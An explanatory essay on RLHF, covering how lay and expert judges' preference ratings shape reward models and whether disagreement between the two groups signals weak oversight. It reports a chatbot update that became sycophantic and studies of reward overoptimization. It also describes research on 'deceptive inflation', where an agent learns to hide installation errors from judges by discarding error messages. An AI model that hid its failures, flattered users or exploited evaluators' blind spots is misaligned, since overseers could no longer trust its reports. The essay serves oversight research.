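# Disagreement between expert and lay judges as a warning signal for AI oversight

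## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Chatbot developers use it because much of what they want from an answer, such as clarity or sound advice, is hard to write as a rule a computer could apply. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model predicts people will favor. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time, and developers still collect people's preferences.

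Many of the people who compare answers have no training in the subject. A specialist may rank the same answers differently. The disagreement might show where training rewards pleasing the judges over being right, or it might reflect an ordinary difference in taste.

### From two answers to a changed chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about an itchy red ring on their forearm that has a scaly edge and has been growing for two weeks. The developer has the chatbot write two answers. Answer A says, in a warm and confident tone, that this is eczema, which is very common, and that a mild steroid cream from the pharmacy will clear it up. Answer B is more clumsily worded. It says that ringworm, a fungal infection, is more likely, and warns that steroid cream can make a fungal infection worse while hiding it. It suggests an antifungal cream, and a visit to the doctor if the ring is still there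 after a few weeks.

A judge, paid per comparison, reads two answers to a question and picks the one they prefer. The question, both answers and the choice form one record of preference data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons.

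The developer then uses these records to train a reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number. The number has no meaning by itself. Only the difference between two scores counts, through this formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted probability that a judge prefers A. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Each recorded choice carries a penalty of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the formula gave to the choice the judge made. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty.

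Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to modern neural networks and compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. One aim from the start was to let non-expert users teach the system, which is reasonable for a robot learning to do a backflip, since anyone can see whether it landed.

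In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot itself by giving it a large number of questions, having the reward model score its answers, and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same process for ChatGPT, with several reward signals combined under different weights. A simpler technique, best-of-n selection, leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, the next person with a ring-shaped rash is more likely to hear that it is eczema. People with other complaints may also be affected, because the reward model scores answers that no judge has read. If it has learned that judges prefer assured, soothing answers, it can give such answers high scores on topics unrelated to skin.

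### What the reward model inherits

The formula takes no account of whether an answer about skin is true. Suppose 73 of 100 lay judges choose answer A. The scores that best fit those choices put A ahead by $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. If 90 of 100 dermatologists would choose B, a reward model trained on their choices would put B ahead by about 2.2. Both reward models would fit their data as well as the data allow, but they would push the chatbot in opposite directions. Casper and colleagues point out that because the reward model learns from human approval, a chatbot can gain reward from any difference between what is good and what people rate highly. They give the example of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object but was judged from flat images. It learned instead to move between the viewer and the object, because the judges could not tell the difference on a screen.

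Careless errors do less damage than errors that raters share. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so even a clearly worse clip wins about one comparison in twenty. Such errors blur the scores, but they don't change the order of the clips, and they average out as comparisons accumulate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified model that random noise in the labels does not change the basic relation between data and improvement. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the developer lets the chatbot move far enough from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

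An error that most judges share never averages out. If lay readers consistently mistake confidence for competence, more comparisons will only increase the reward model's confidence that the steroid cream is the better advice. Agreement among the judges offers little protection against this. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A fresh group, who had produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and liked the trained models about as much. This is good evidence that the reward model had not just fitted the quirks of a few people. But the fresh group came from the same vendors, and two groups of lay judges can agree about a rash because both have made the same mistake.

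Optimization then magnifies the reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An answer's score is its real quality plus an error. The best-scoring answer out of ten thousand is probably a good one, but its score probably also includes a large error in its favour, and that error tends to grow as more answers are searched. Gao and colleagues measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges, training smaller reward models on its choices, and optimizing against the small ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ measures how far the outputs have moved from the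 original chatbot's and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, so optimization beyond $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ does harm. Simple independent noise would have slowed the rise without reversing it, so the small models' errors must have been more than simple noise. In the case of the rash, if judges over-reward reassurance, the chatbot learns to reassure more and more, long past the point where it helps anyone.

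The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues both used a large reward model in place of human judges as the standard of quality, because human labels cost too much. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore a decline in that model's scores. The experiments cannot show whether those scores were right, because they had no other standard to compare them with.

### Who supplies the judgments now

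Outsiders know much more about who makes these judgments than about how many each group makes. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers, engaged through data platforms, for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from December 2025, quotes a list of training sources for the earlier Claude 4 models that includes data-labeling services, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data generated internally. The list covers all kinds of training data, so it does not show how much of the judging each group did.

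Users provide some of these judgments while using a chatbot. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI also shows some users two versions of a model to see which they like. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert describes an industry built around such choices. Arena, a company that grew out of a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of offering comparison tests to businesses. Lambert says a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and that the buyer throws away much of the first batches.

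Specialists have become a larger part of this market. A 2026 article from Rutgers University, on a study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol, describes a gig economy in which scientists, lawyers and doctors sell their work by the hour to data firms, which sell it on to AI labs. According to the article, the era of relying on low-paid workers for simple annotation is largely over. That may be true of tasks like drawing boxes around motorcycles, but Anthropic's system card shows that crowd workers still choose between answers. The article also mostly describes experts demonstrating tasks. A lab can buy example answers from a dermatologist and still have someone with no medical experience choose which of two answers is better.

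Language models also do some of the judging. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentioned their use as reward models and in constitutional AI, where a model assesses outputs against written principles. Lambert (2026) listed the balance between human and AI feedback as an open question in the field. AI judges are inexpensive and can work around the clock, but developers commonly train them on human preferences, so they can reproduce the errors in human judgments.

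Some tasks need no human judge because a program can check the result, for example by comparing a final answer in mathematics or running code against tests. Lambert gives the example of an instruction to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only, which a few lines of code can verify. Developers rely on human preferences where no such check exists, which happens for two different reasons. There may be no right answer, as with a poem or the kinder of two tones. In the cases that interest Leike, such as whether a statement is true or whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long task, there is often a right answer, but the developer cannot determine it. The rash is one of these cases. A skin scraping under a microscope would usually settle whether there is a fungus, but the developer of a chatbot has no scraping to examine.

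### Two kinds of judge

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does and correcting any faults found. In RLHF, the judges' choices provide much of this checking and correction. An expert judge has recognised training or long practice in the subject of the output being rated, and a lay judge has neither. These terms are relative to the task, so a dermatologist is an expert judge of the two answers about the rash but a lay judge of a sonnet or a tax return. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired had passed a screening test for spotting harmful outputs and for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, and they worked from detailed instructions, but this did not make them expert judges of skin disease.

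An answer key is a fact or outcome, established independently of the judges, that shows which judgment was right. The skin scraping would be one. With an answer key, we can count how often each group is right. More often there is no answer key, and the groups are harder to compare.

One proposal is to have experts and lay judges rate the same outputs and look for an expert-lay gap, meaning a systematic difference between the two groups beyond the disagreement within each. A wide gap may mean that oversight is weak because the people supplying the training signal can't tell good outputs from bad ones. The appeal is largely practical. No developer can pay dermatologists to read every answer about a rash, but a few hundred answers rated by both groups might show where lay judgments are unreliable. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests such places exist. People checking a model's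 summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time to find them.

OpenAI seems to have disregarded this kind of warning when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. Before the launch, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers, who knew how the model was meant to behave, said it felt slightly off. The company went with the users' judgment and released the update. Within days it began withdrawing it because the model had started to flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI concluded that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed. The episode is suggestive but not a clean test. The testers had not identified flattery as the problem, several were more worried about tone and style, and their unease looks more like foresight now that the outcome is known.

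Experts and lay judges may also disagree because they want different things from an answer. A dermatologist might prefer answer B because it names the likelier disease, because it is cautious about diagnosing from a description, or because it is written the way doctors write. Only the first reason concerns accuracy. Lay judges, meanwhile, may know something about what a worried person can understand and act on. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned a model with "a specific group of people", mostly their own labelers and researchers, and a panel of specialists would also be a specific group. If taste or professional habit explains the gap, replacing lay judges with dermatologists would train the chatbot to please different people, and could give the person with the rash an answer that is no more accurate and much harder to use.

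## What a gap between two groups of judges can and cannot prove

A rating shows that a dermatologist preferred answer B, but not why. A simple model of how judges produce ratings shows how much we can infer from only the gap between expert and lay ratings.

Let $q$ stand for the true quality of an answer, and $s$ for its surface appeal, meaning fluency, confidence, warmth and anything else that raises ratings without making the answer better. A lay rating $L$ and an expert rating $E$ of the same answer are then

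$$L = q + b_L s + e_L \qquad\qquad E = q + b_E s + e_E$$

The weights $b_L$ and $b_E$ are the number of points that each unit of surface appeal adds to a rating. A judge with a weight of 0 responds only to quality, one with a weight of 1 credits surface appeal as much as quality, and one with a negative weight marks answers down for surface appeal. The last term is noise, which varies between ratings and averages zero.

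If many judges of each kind rate the answer, the noise averages out. Quality appears in both averages, so subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\bar{L} - \bar{E} = (b_L - b_E)\,s$$

The gap depends only on the answer's surface appeal and the difference between the two groups' biases. Suppose answer A, the confident one about eczema, has a surface appeal of 2. If lay judges give that appeal a weight of 1 and dermatologists give it a weight of 0, the lay average is two points higher. But the gap is also two points if lay judges are unbiased and dermatologists give it a weight of −1 because they distrust anything that sounds friendly. If both groups give it a weight of 1, both overrate the answer by two points and there is no gap.

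That last case is a shared blind spot. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same limit for panels of automated judges, whose disagreements give no information about errors that every judge endorses.

### Keeping the best of sixteen

The model also shows what happens when a developer uses lay ratings for best-of-n selection. Suppose the developer chooses from 16 answers. Quality and surface appeal are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. There is no noise, and the lay judges give surface appeal a weight of 1, so the lay score is $q + s$.

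The variances of independent quantities add, so the lay score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer's lay score averages about 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.5. Quality and surface appeal vary equally and count equally, so each contributes half of this, or 1.25. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that selection divides its gain between true quality and independent error in proportion to their variances. Judges who responded to quality alone would have picked an answer 1.77 better than average, so the lay judges' bias removes about 30% of the possible improvement.

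What the experts report about the winning answer depends on their own bias:

| Experts' weight on surface appeal | Lay score | Expert score | Gap | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

True quality is the same in every row because only the lay judges made the selection. If the experts are unbiased, the gap equals how much the lay score exaggerates the improvement. If the experts share the lay bias, both groups report an improvement of 2.5, twice the real one, and the error can't be detected from the ratings. If the experts dislike polish, the gap is twice as wide as it should be, and the experts report no improvement despite the real one.

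Agreement among the lay judges would not reveal the problem either. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) defines the reliability of a score as the share of its variance that comes from true quality. In this example, that share is one half. But the example has no noise, so any two lay judges would agree perfectly, and a developer who estimated reliability from their agreement would get 1.

Quality still rises in this example, whereas it eventually declined in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that no such decline can occur when errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are sufficiently rare, and suggests that the errors in the experiments did depend on quality. The rating model can reproduce such a decline. Suppose soothing answers tend to be worse because they leave out warnings, so $q$ and $s$ have a correlation of −0.6, and lay judges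 have a weight of 2. Best-of-16 selection then raises the lay score by about 2.8 and lowers quality by about 0.2.

A bias that is harmless on ordinary answers can also become serious on optimized ones. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, one participant argues that an approximate measure of what people want is safe to optimize only if it is roughly right everywhere. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then lengthen answers past the point where extra length helps. A small gap on everyday answers is therefore weak evidence about the answers that optimization will find.

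A developer who distrusts both groups might try to measure surface appeal directly, for instance by counting length, and subtract its effect from the judges' scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests this on AI judges that favour long answers. When the test was designed so that length was unrelated to accuracy, the correction increased the share of truly best items that were recovered from 46% to 72%. In simulations where the favoured feature was correlated with quality, the correction began to do harm once the correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. The threshold was lower for judges with a weaker bias. Clear writing and sound advice often go together, so a developer who subtracts credit for the writing may also penalize the advice.

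### Level and ranking

A gap between expert and lay scores may only mean that experts are harsher. If dermatologists scored every answer about rashes two points lower than lay judges did, the gap would be large, but both groups would rank the answers in the same order. A reward model trained on comparisons would be the same with either group, because comparisons depend only on the differences between scores.

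Two groups can also give the same average score but prefer different answers. Suppose answer A has a quality of −0.5 and a surface appeal of 1, and answer B has a quality of 0.5 and a surface appeal of −1. Lay judges who give surface appeal a weight of 1 score them 0.5 and −0.5, while unbiased experts score them −0.5 and 0.5. Both averages are zero, but the groups choose opposite winners, and this is the disagreement that matters for training.

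A judge's scores can correlate well with true quality across a dataset even if the judge can't pick out the best answer to each question. The correlation may arise because some questions get good answers and others get bad ones, and the judge can tell those apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidate answers to one question, with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge who ties all four at the top leaves the choice to chance, so the expected quality is about 0.74 rather than 0.90.

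Rankings of whole models can also hide disagreement about single answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these. The two groups still ranked the six models identically, because the reversals largely cancelled out in each model's average. Jha warns against relying on this match, because with ten models spread over the same range of win rates, switching groups would have about an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank. Even when the rankings match, a reward model learns from the individual comparisons, where the reversals do not cancel out.

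A gap in level is still useful for some purposes. A company that releases a model once 80% of its answers are rated "acceptable" will decide differently depending on which group it asks. Developers can also remove a constant difference in harshness by measuring how much the gap changes between the start and end of optimization. In practice, the 1.25 in the best-of-16 example would show up as this change.

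### Allowing for noise

Researchers often summarize agreement in ranking with a correlation between the two groups' ratings. Noise pulls this number toward zero even when the groups hold the same underlying view. It doesn't change how far the two sets of ratings move together on average, but it does spread each set out, and a correlation is the shared movement divided by the spread. Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

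$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_L R_E}}$$

$R_L$ and $R_E$ are the within-group reliabilities of the lay and expert ratings. Each runs from 0 to 1, and researchers can estimate it by having similar judges rate the same outputs, or by having the same judges rate them again. If both reliabilities are 0.3, two groups with identical underlying views will show a raw correlation of 0.3. That low correlation is due to noise in the ratings and is not evidence of an expert-lay gap.

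In the rating model, lay judges with a bias weight of 1 and unbiased experts have an underlying correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the raw correlation would be about 0.39, and dividing by $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6}$ brings it back to 0.71. If both groups had a bias weight of 1, the corrected correlation would be 1, because the correction removes the effect of noise but not of a shared bias, which therefore looks like reliable judgment.

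Each group's reliability figure has to match the ratings being compared. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.371 for a single trained rater of second-language fluency and 0.979 for the average of 80 raters. By the standard formula for averages, the average of five such raters would have a reliability of about 0.75. A study that compares one dermatologist with the average of 80 lay judges therefore needs a single-rater reliability for the dermatologist and an 80-rater reliability for the crowd.

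The apparent size of a gap also depends on the kind of reliability researchers use to correct for noise. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, found a raw correlation of 0.70 between ratings of still and moving images. Correcting for how consistent ratings are on retest raised the correlation to 0.96, which suggests the two sets of ratings are nearly identical. Using a higher reliability from one of the included studies raised it only to 0.83, which leaves a noticeable difference.

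The correction is also unstable in small studies. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated realistic data from psychological tasks with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a standard error that accounts for uncertainty in both the raw correlation and the reliabilities. If the standard errors were 0.08 for the raw correlation and 0.1 for each reliability, the 95% interval for the corrected 0.71 above would run from about 0.37 to 1.05, which is compatible with either a large difference between the groups or none.

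Finally, the formula assumes that the two groups' errors are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that related errors can raise a correlation as well as lower it. If every judge reads answer A first, and both groups slightly prefer whatever they read first, the groups will seem to agree more than they do.

### Five reasons the two groups may differ

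The gap that matters most for oversight comes from errors that lay judges cannot see. A lay judge who doesn't know that steroid cream can hide a fungal infection will go by what they can see, such as how sure the answer sounds. In the model, lay judges therefore give surface appeal a large weight and experts give it a smaller one, and training on the lay ratings teaches the chatbot to sound sure.

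Expert and lay judges can disagree simply because the experts have seen more examples, even if neither group has missed a fact. An editor who has read thousands of short stories may be tired of a device that delights someone meeting it for the first time. This kind of fatigue is relevant to chatbots because users of a popular one also read a great many of its answers. A lay judge's rating of a single answer may be a poor guide to what the same person will think after a year.

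The groups may also have different aims, in which case each group has its own $q$ and the model is wrong to assume a single one. The person with the rash wants to know what to do tonight, and the dermatologist wants to avoid a wrong diagnosis. Experts also differ among themselves in this way. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who rated the safety of mental-health AI disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores does not settle the disagreement and may produce a standard that none of them holds.

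Professional convention and status can bias the experts. A dermatologist may mark an answer down for using everyday words, or up for recommending a visit to a dermatologist. The expert weight is then no longer zero, so the gap doesn't measure the lay judges' error. If lay judges have the opposite bias, the gap is larger than their error, as in the last row of the table.

The remaining cause is noise, which is larger than one might expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. If they had first called an answer much better, they preferred it again 73.9% of the time. If they had called it slightly better, they preferred it again 58.6% of the time, not far above a coin toss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded choices reflect no preference, because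 people asked to pick an answer will pick one even if they have no preference.

In Jha's data, two experts judging the same comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the "expert choice" often depended on a tie-breaking rule. Across the whole dataset, the share of comparisons in which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule. Jha avoided tie-breaking by counting only comparisons in which both pairs of judges were unanimous, and the share was 9.2%. But unanimous pairs can still differ by chance. Suppose experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable, and each judge had an 80% chance of choosing the more popular answer in any comparison. Leaving ties aside, two unanimous pairs would choose opposite winners about 11% of the time. The 9.2% therefore does not by itself establish a gap between experts and lay judges.

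Several of these causes can operate at once, and separating them takes further tests, because each can produce the same difference in ratings.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

The rating model includes the judges' bias but doesn't explain it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how bias can arise in a judge who values the right things but has an incomplete or mistaken picture of what the AI system did.

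In the main example, a software agent installs two packages on a user's computer while a judge reads the log. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error message unless the agent has added a short command that discards error messages. Without a message about the second package, the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. The judge assigns a probability to each possibility and rates the log by its expected value. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5 and not attempting the installation is worth 0. A trusting judge, who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, rates the log −0.5, while a suspicious judge, who puts it at 90%, rates it −4.5. If most judges are trusting, the agent learns in training to hide its errors.

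In general, each course of events has a true value $G$ and an apparent value $G_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G$ over everything the judge thinks may have happened. Standard RLHF treats the judge's choices as if they reflected $G$, and so trains the system to maximize $G_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues split the difference into two errors:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad\qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

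The quantity $E^+$ is how far the judge overestimates what happened, and $E^-$ is how far the judge underestimates it. A system can go wrong in two ways, each defined by comparison with a system that behaves as well as possible. In deceptive inflation, the judge overestimates the system more on average, and its apparent value is higher. The definition does not require any intention to deceive. In overjustification, the judge underestimates the system less, but its true value is lower because it has spent effort on making a good impression. For example, an agent might print long logs that nobody wants to read because a sceptical judge would otherwise assume it had done nothing.

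Their main theorem covers cases where training selects the behaviour with the highest apparent value, but the best behaviour is a different one with a lower apparent value. If the same events always look the same to the judge, the trained system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the best system to the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference between them grows. That can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

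Expertise therefore helps only insofar as it changes what a judge believes. A system administrator who reads the same silent log may suspect a hidden failure where a lay judge suspects nothing, and the two will rate it differently. But if the log looks exactly like one from a successful installation, neither judge has evidence of the failure, and showing them the rest of the computer would help more than hiring better-qualified judges.

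Lang and colleagues also ask whether a developer who knew exactly what the judges believed could work backwards from their choices to the true values. Sometimes this is possible, but in other cases different sets of values would lead to identical choices, and even unlimited data could not tell them apart. They call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the judges whether or not the agent was discarding error messages. Their choices reveal only an average value for the two cases, so the data cannot rule out a high value for discarding errors. In four small simulations, standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training that took account of the judge's beliefs produced it in three, one of which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

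In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a judge who thinks in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole, because people do not really assign probabilities to every possible course of events. The true value of the code is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the judge cares about it. The judge's rating applies the same weights to the features the judge believes are present. Their "human belief model" specifies the features, how strongly each is really present, how strongly the judge believes it to be present, and any prior limits on the weights.

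One of their examples shows how a missed error can mislead training and how a developer might recover from it. A judge rates four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one contains a security hole. Because the judge thinks all four are free of security holes, the ratings don't show how much the judge minds them. A reward function that gives extra points for security holes fits the ratings as well as the correct one does. A fifth piece of code can settle the question if the judge sees only one difference between it and the flawed code, a security hole that the judge does notice. If the judge gives the flawed code 2 and the new code −3, a security hole must be worth −5. A developer who knows that the judge overlooked the hole in the flawed code can then correct its score from 2 to −3.

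Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no ambiguity about true values. Their central theorem is that a model is complete whenever the true features of everything the system could do are weighted combinations of the features the judge believes they have seen. The judge may therefore misread some outputs, as with the flawed code, as long as the features they believe they see across all the rated outputs can still be combined to produce the true ones.

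These results depend on strong assumptions. Both papers describe a single judge with fixed values. Lang and colleagues assume that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and Lang and Forré assume in their main analysis that the judge can state exact scores. Both methods for recovering true values also require the developer to know what the judge believed. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes about values. Lang and Forré let the developer use a broader belief model instead, as long as it is complete and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the proposal is preliminary and they did not test it.

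A developer who sees only the ratings cannot tell whether a lay judge missed the security hole or noticed it and did not mind. Asking the judges what they noticed would help, provided they can say.

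## Blind comparisons of writing and art, where there is no answer key

No test can show which judgment of a short story or painting is right, whereas a skin scraping can show which answer about a rash was right. Researchers comparing expert and lay judgments of writing and art therefore have to rely on the votes, the reasons people give, and how the judgments change when the works or labels are changed. Developers face the same problem when they collect preference data on a chatbot's stories and poems, or on the style of its ordinary answers.

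### Twenty-eight writers against three chatbots

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people and language models imitate 50 celebrated authors, from Virginia Woolf to Han Kang. The people were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. For each author, three writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage, and each wrote up to 450 words based on the summary. Three chatbot models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works, excluding the passage it had to imitate.

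Judges then compared an AI passage with a human one, without knowing which was which. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In the other, they also saw the original passage and chose the imitation closer to it in voice and style. The expert judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the lay judges were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Each pair received three expert verdicts and about 20 lay ones, for a total of 10,920 verdicts.

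Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio here is the odds that a judge picks the AI passage divided by the odds that the judge picks the human one. If judges pick the AI passage 75% of the time, the odds are 3 for the AI passage and 1/3 for the human one. The ratio is then 9, even though judges picked the AI passage only three times as often. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means judges preferred the human passages.

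| AI text | Question | Experts chose AI | Odds ratio | Lay judges chose AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 27% | 0.13 | 57% | 1.82 |
| Prompted | Style | 29% | 0.16 | 51% | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 58% | 1.87 | 70% | 5.42 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 74% | 8.16 | 80% | 16.65 |

The percentages for prompted text are averages over the three models. Lay judges thought this text slightly better written than the work of trained writers, while experts rejected it nearly three times out of four. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned text, lay judges by a wider margin. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the groups on quality from 30 percentage points to 12. An earlier version of the analysis, with fewer lay judges, found no significant gap after fine-tuning, but the November 2026 version found one with its larger sample.

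The experts preferred Claude's passages to the writers' 43% of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. Lay judges chose GPT-4o's passages 62% of the time and Claude's 60%, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer relying on lay votes would have had no reason to pick Claude over GPT-4o, although the experts thought Claude wrote much better.

Lay judges agreed with one another only a little more than chance would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.26, while the experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67. This noise can't account for the split between the two groups, because random choices pull a win rate toward 50%. Randomness could have hidden a lay preference for the human writers, but not turned it into a preference for the AI.

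The design has more serious limits. The fine-tuned results come from only 30 AI passages, one per author, and the margins of error account for differences between readers but not for chance variation in the passages the model produced. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the writers were writing in another author's style from 20 samples, while the fine-tuned model had trained on nearly everything that author had published.

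*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports similar results, but it appears to draw on the same 28 writers, with an earlier group of 131 lay judges, so it is not independent support. Its analysis of the judges' reasons is more useful. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organization and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and could be specific. In one comparison that Chakrabarty and colleagues reproduce, two of the three experts separately objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. This suggests that the experts noticed things that lay judges missed, though people who attend similar programs also learn the same vocabulary for defending a preference.

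### Better writing or better disguise

Fine-tuning may have improved the prose, or it may have removed the signs by which experts recognized machine writing while leaving other faults in place. In the second case, the narrower gap between expert and lay judges would be a warning, because experts would now miss faults that lay judges had always missed.

Fine-tuning made the text harder to recognize as AI-generated. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted comparisons, the estimated chance that an expert would call a passage the better written one fell from 69% to 31% as its detection score rose from 0.1 to 0.9. This is limited evidence that experts marked passages down for being detectable, because the software scored almost every human passage near 0 and almost every prompted AI passage near 1. The drop therefore mostly reflects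 the experts' preference for the human passages.

A better clue is that the experts' verdicts on style and quality were more closely correlated for prompted text (0.64) than for fine-tuned text (0.39). The lay judges' correlations differed less, at 0.52 and 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that experts who spotted the mannerisms of AI prose marked it down for both style and quality. The share of a passage's words that belonged to clichés, one such mannerism, explained about 16% of the link between detection scores and expert choices. Three stylistic features together explained about 25%, so most of what put the experts off is still unidentified. Clichés are a fault in writing as well as a sign of AI authorship, so a model that stops using them has improved.

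The lay votes are the best evidence that the writing got better. Lay judges had never penalized recognizable AI text, so they can't have liked the fine-tuned passages more just because those were harder to recognize as AI. With fine-tuning, their preference for GPT-4o's passages rose from 62% to 70% on quality and from 53% to 80% on style, although the prompted comparisons covered more authors. Experts chose the fine-tuned AI passages 58% of the time on quality and 74% on style, whereas one might expect an even split between equally good passages if fine-tuning had only removed a penalty for sounding like a machine. The style question also comes closest to having an answer key, because the original passage was on the screen. When asked to imitate Junot Díaz, for example, the prompted Gemini model wrote a passage full of purple prose, while the fine-tuned model mixed Spanish slang into wry,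 fragmentary sentences much as Díaz does.

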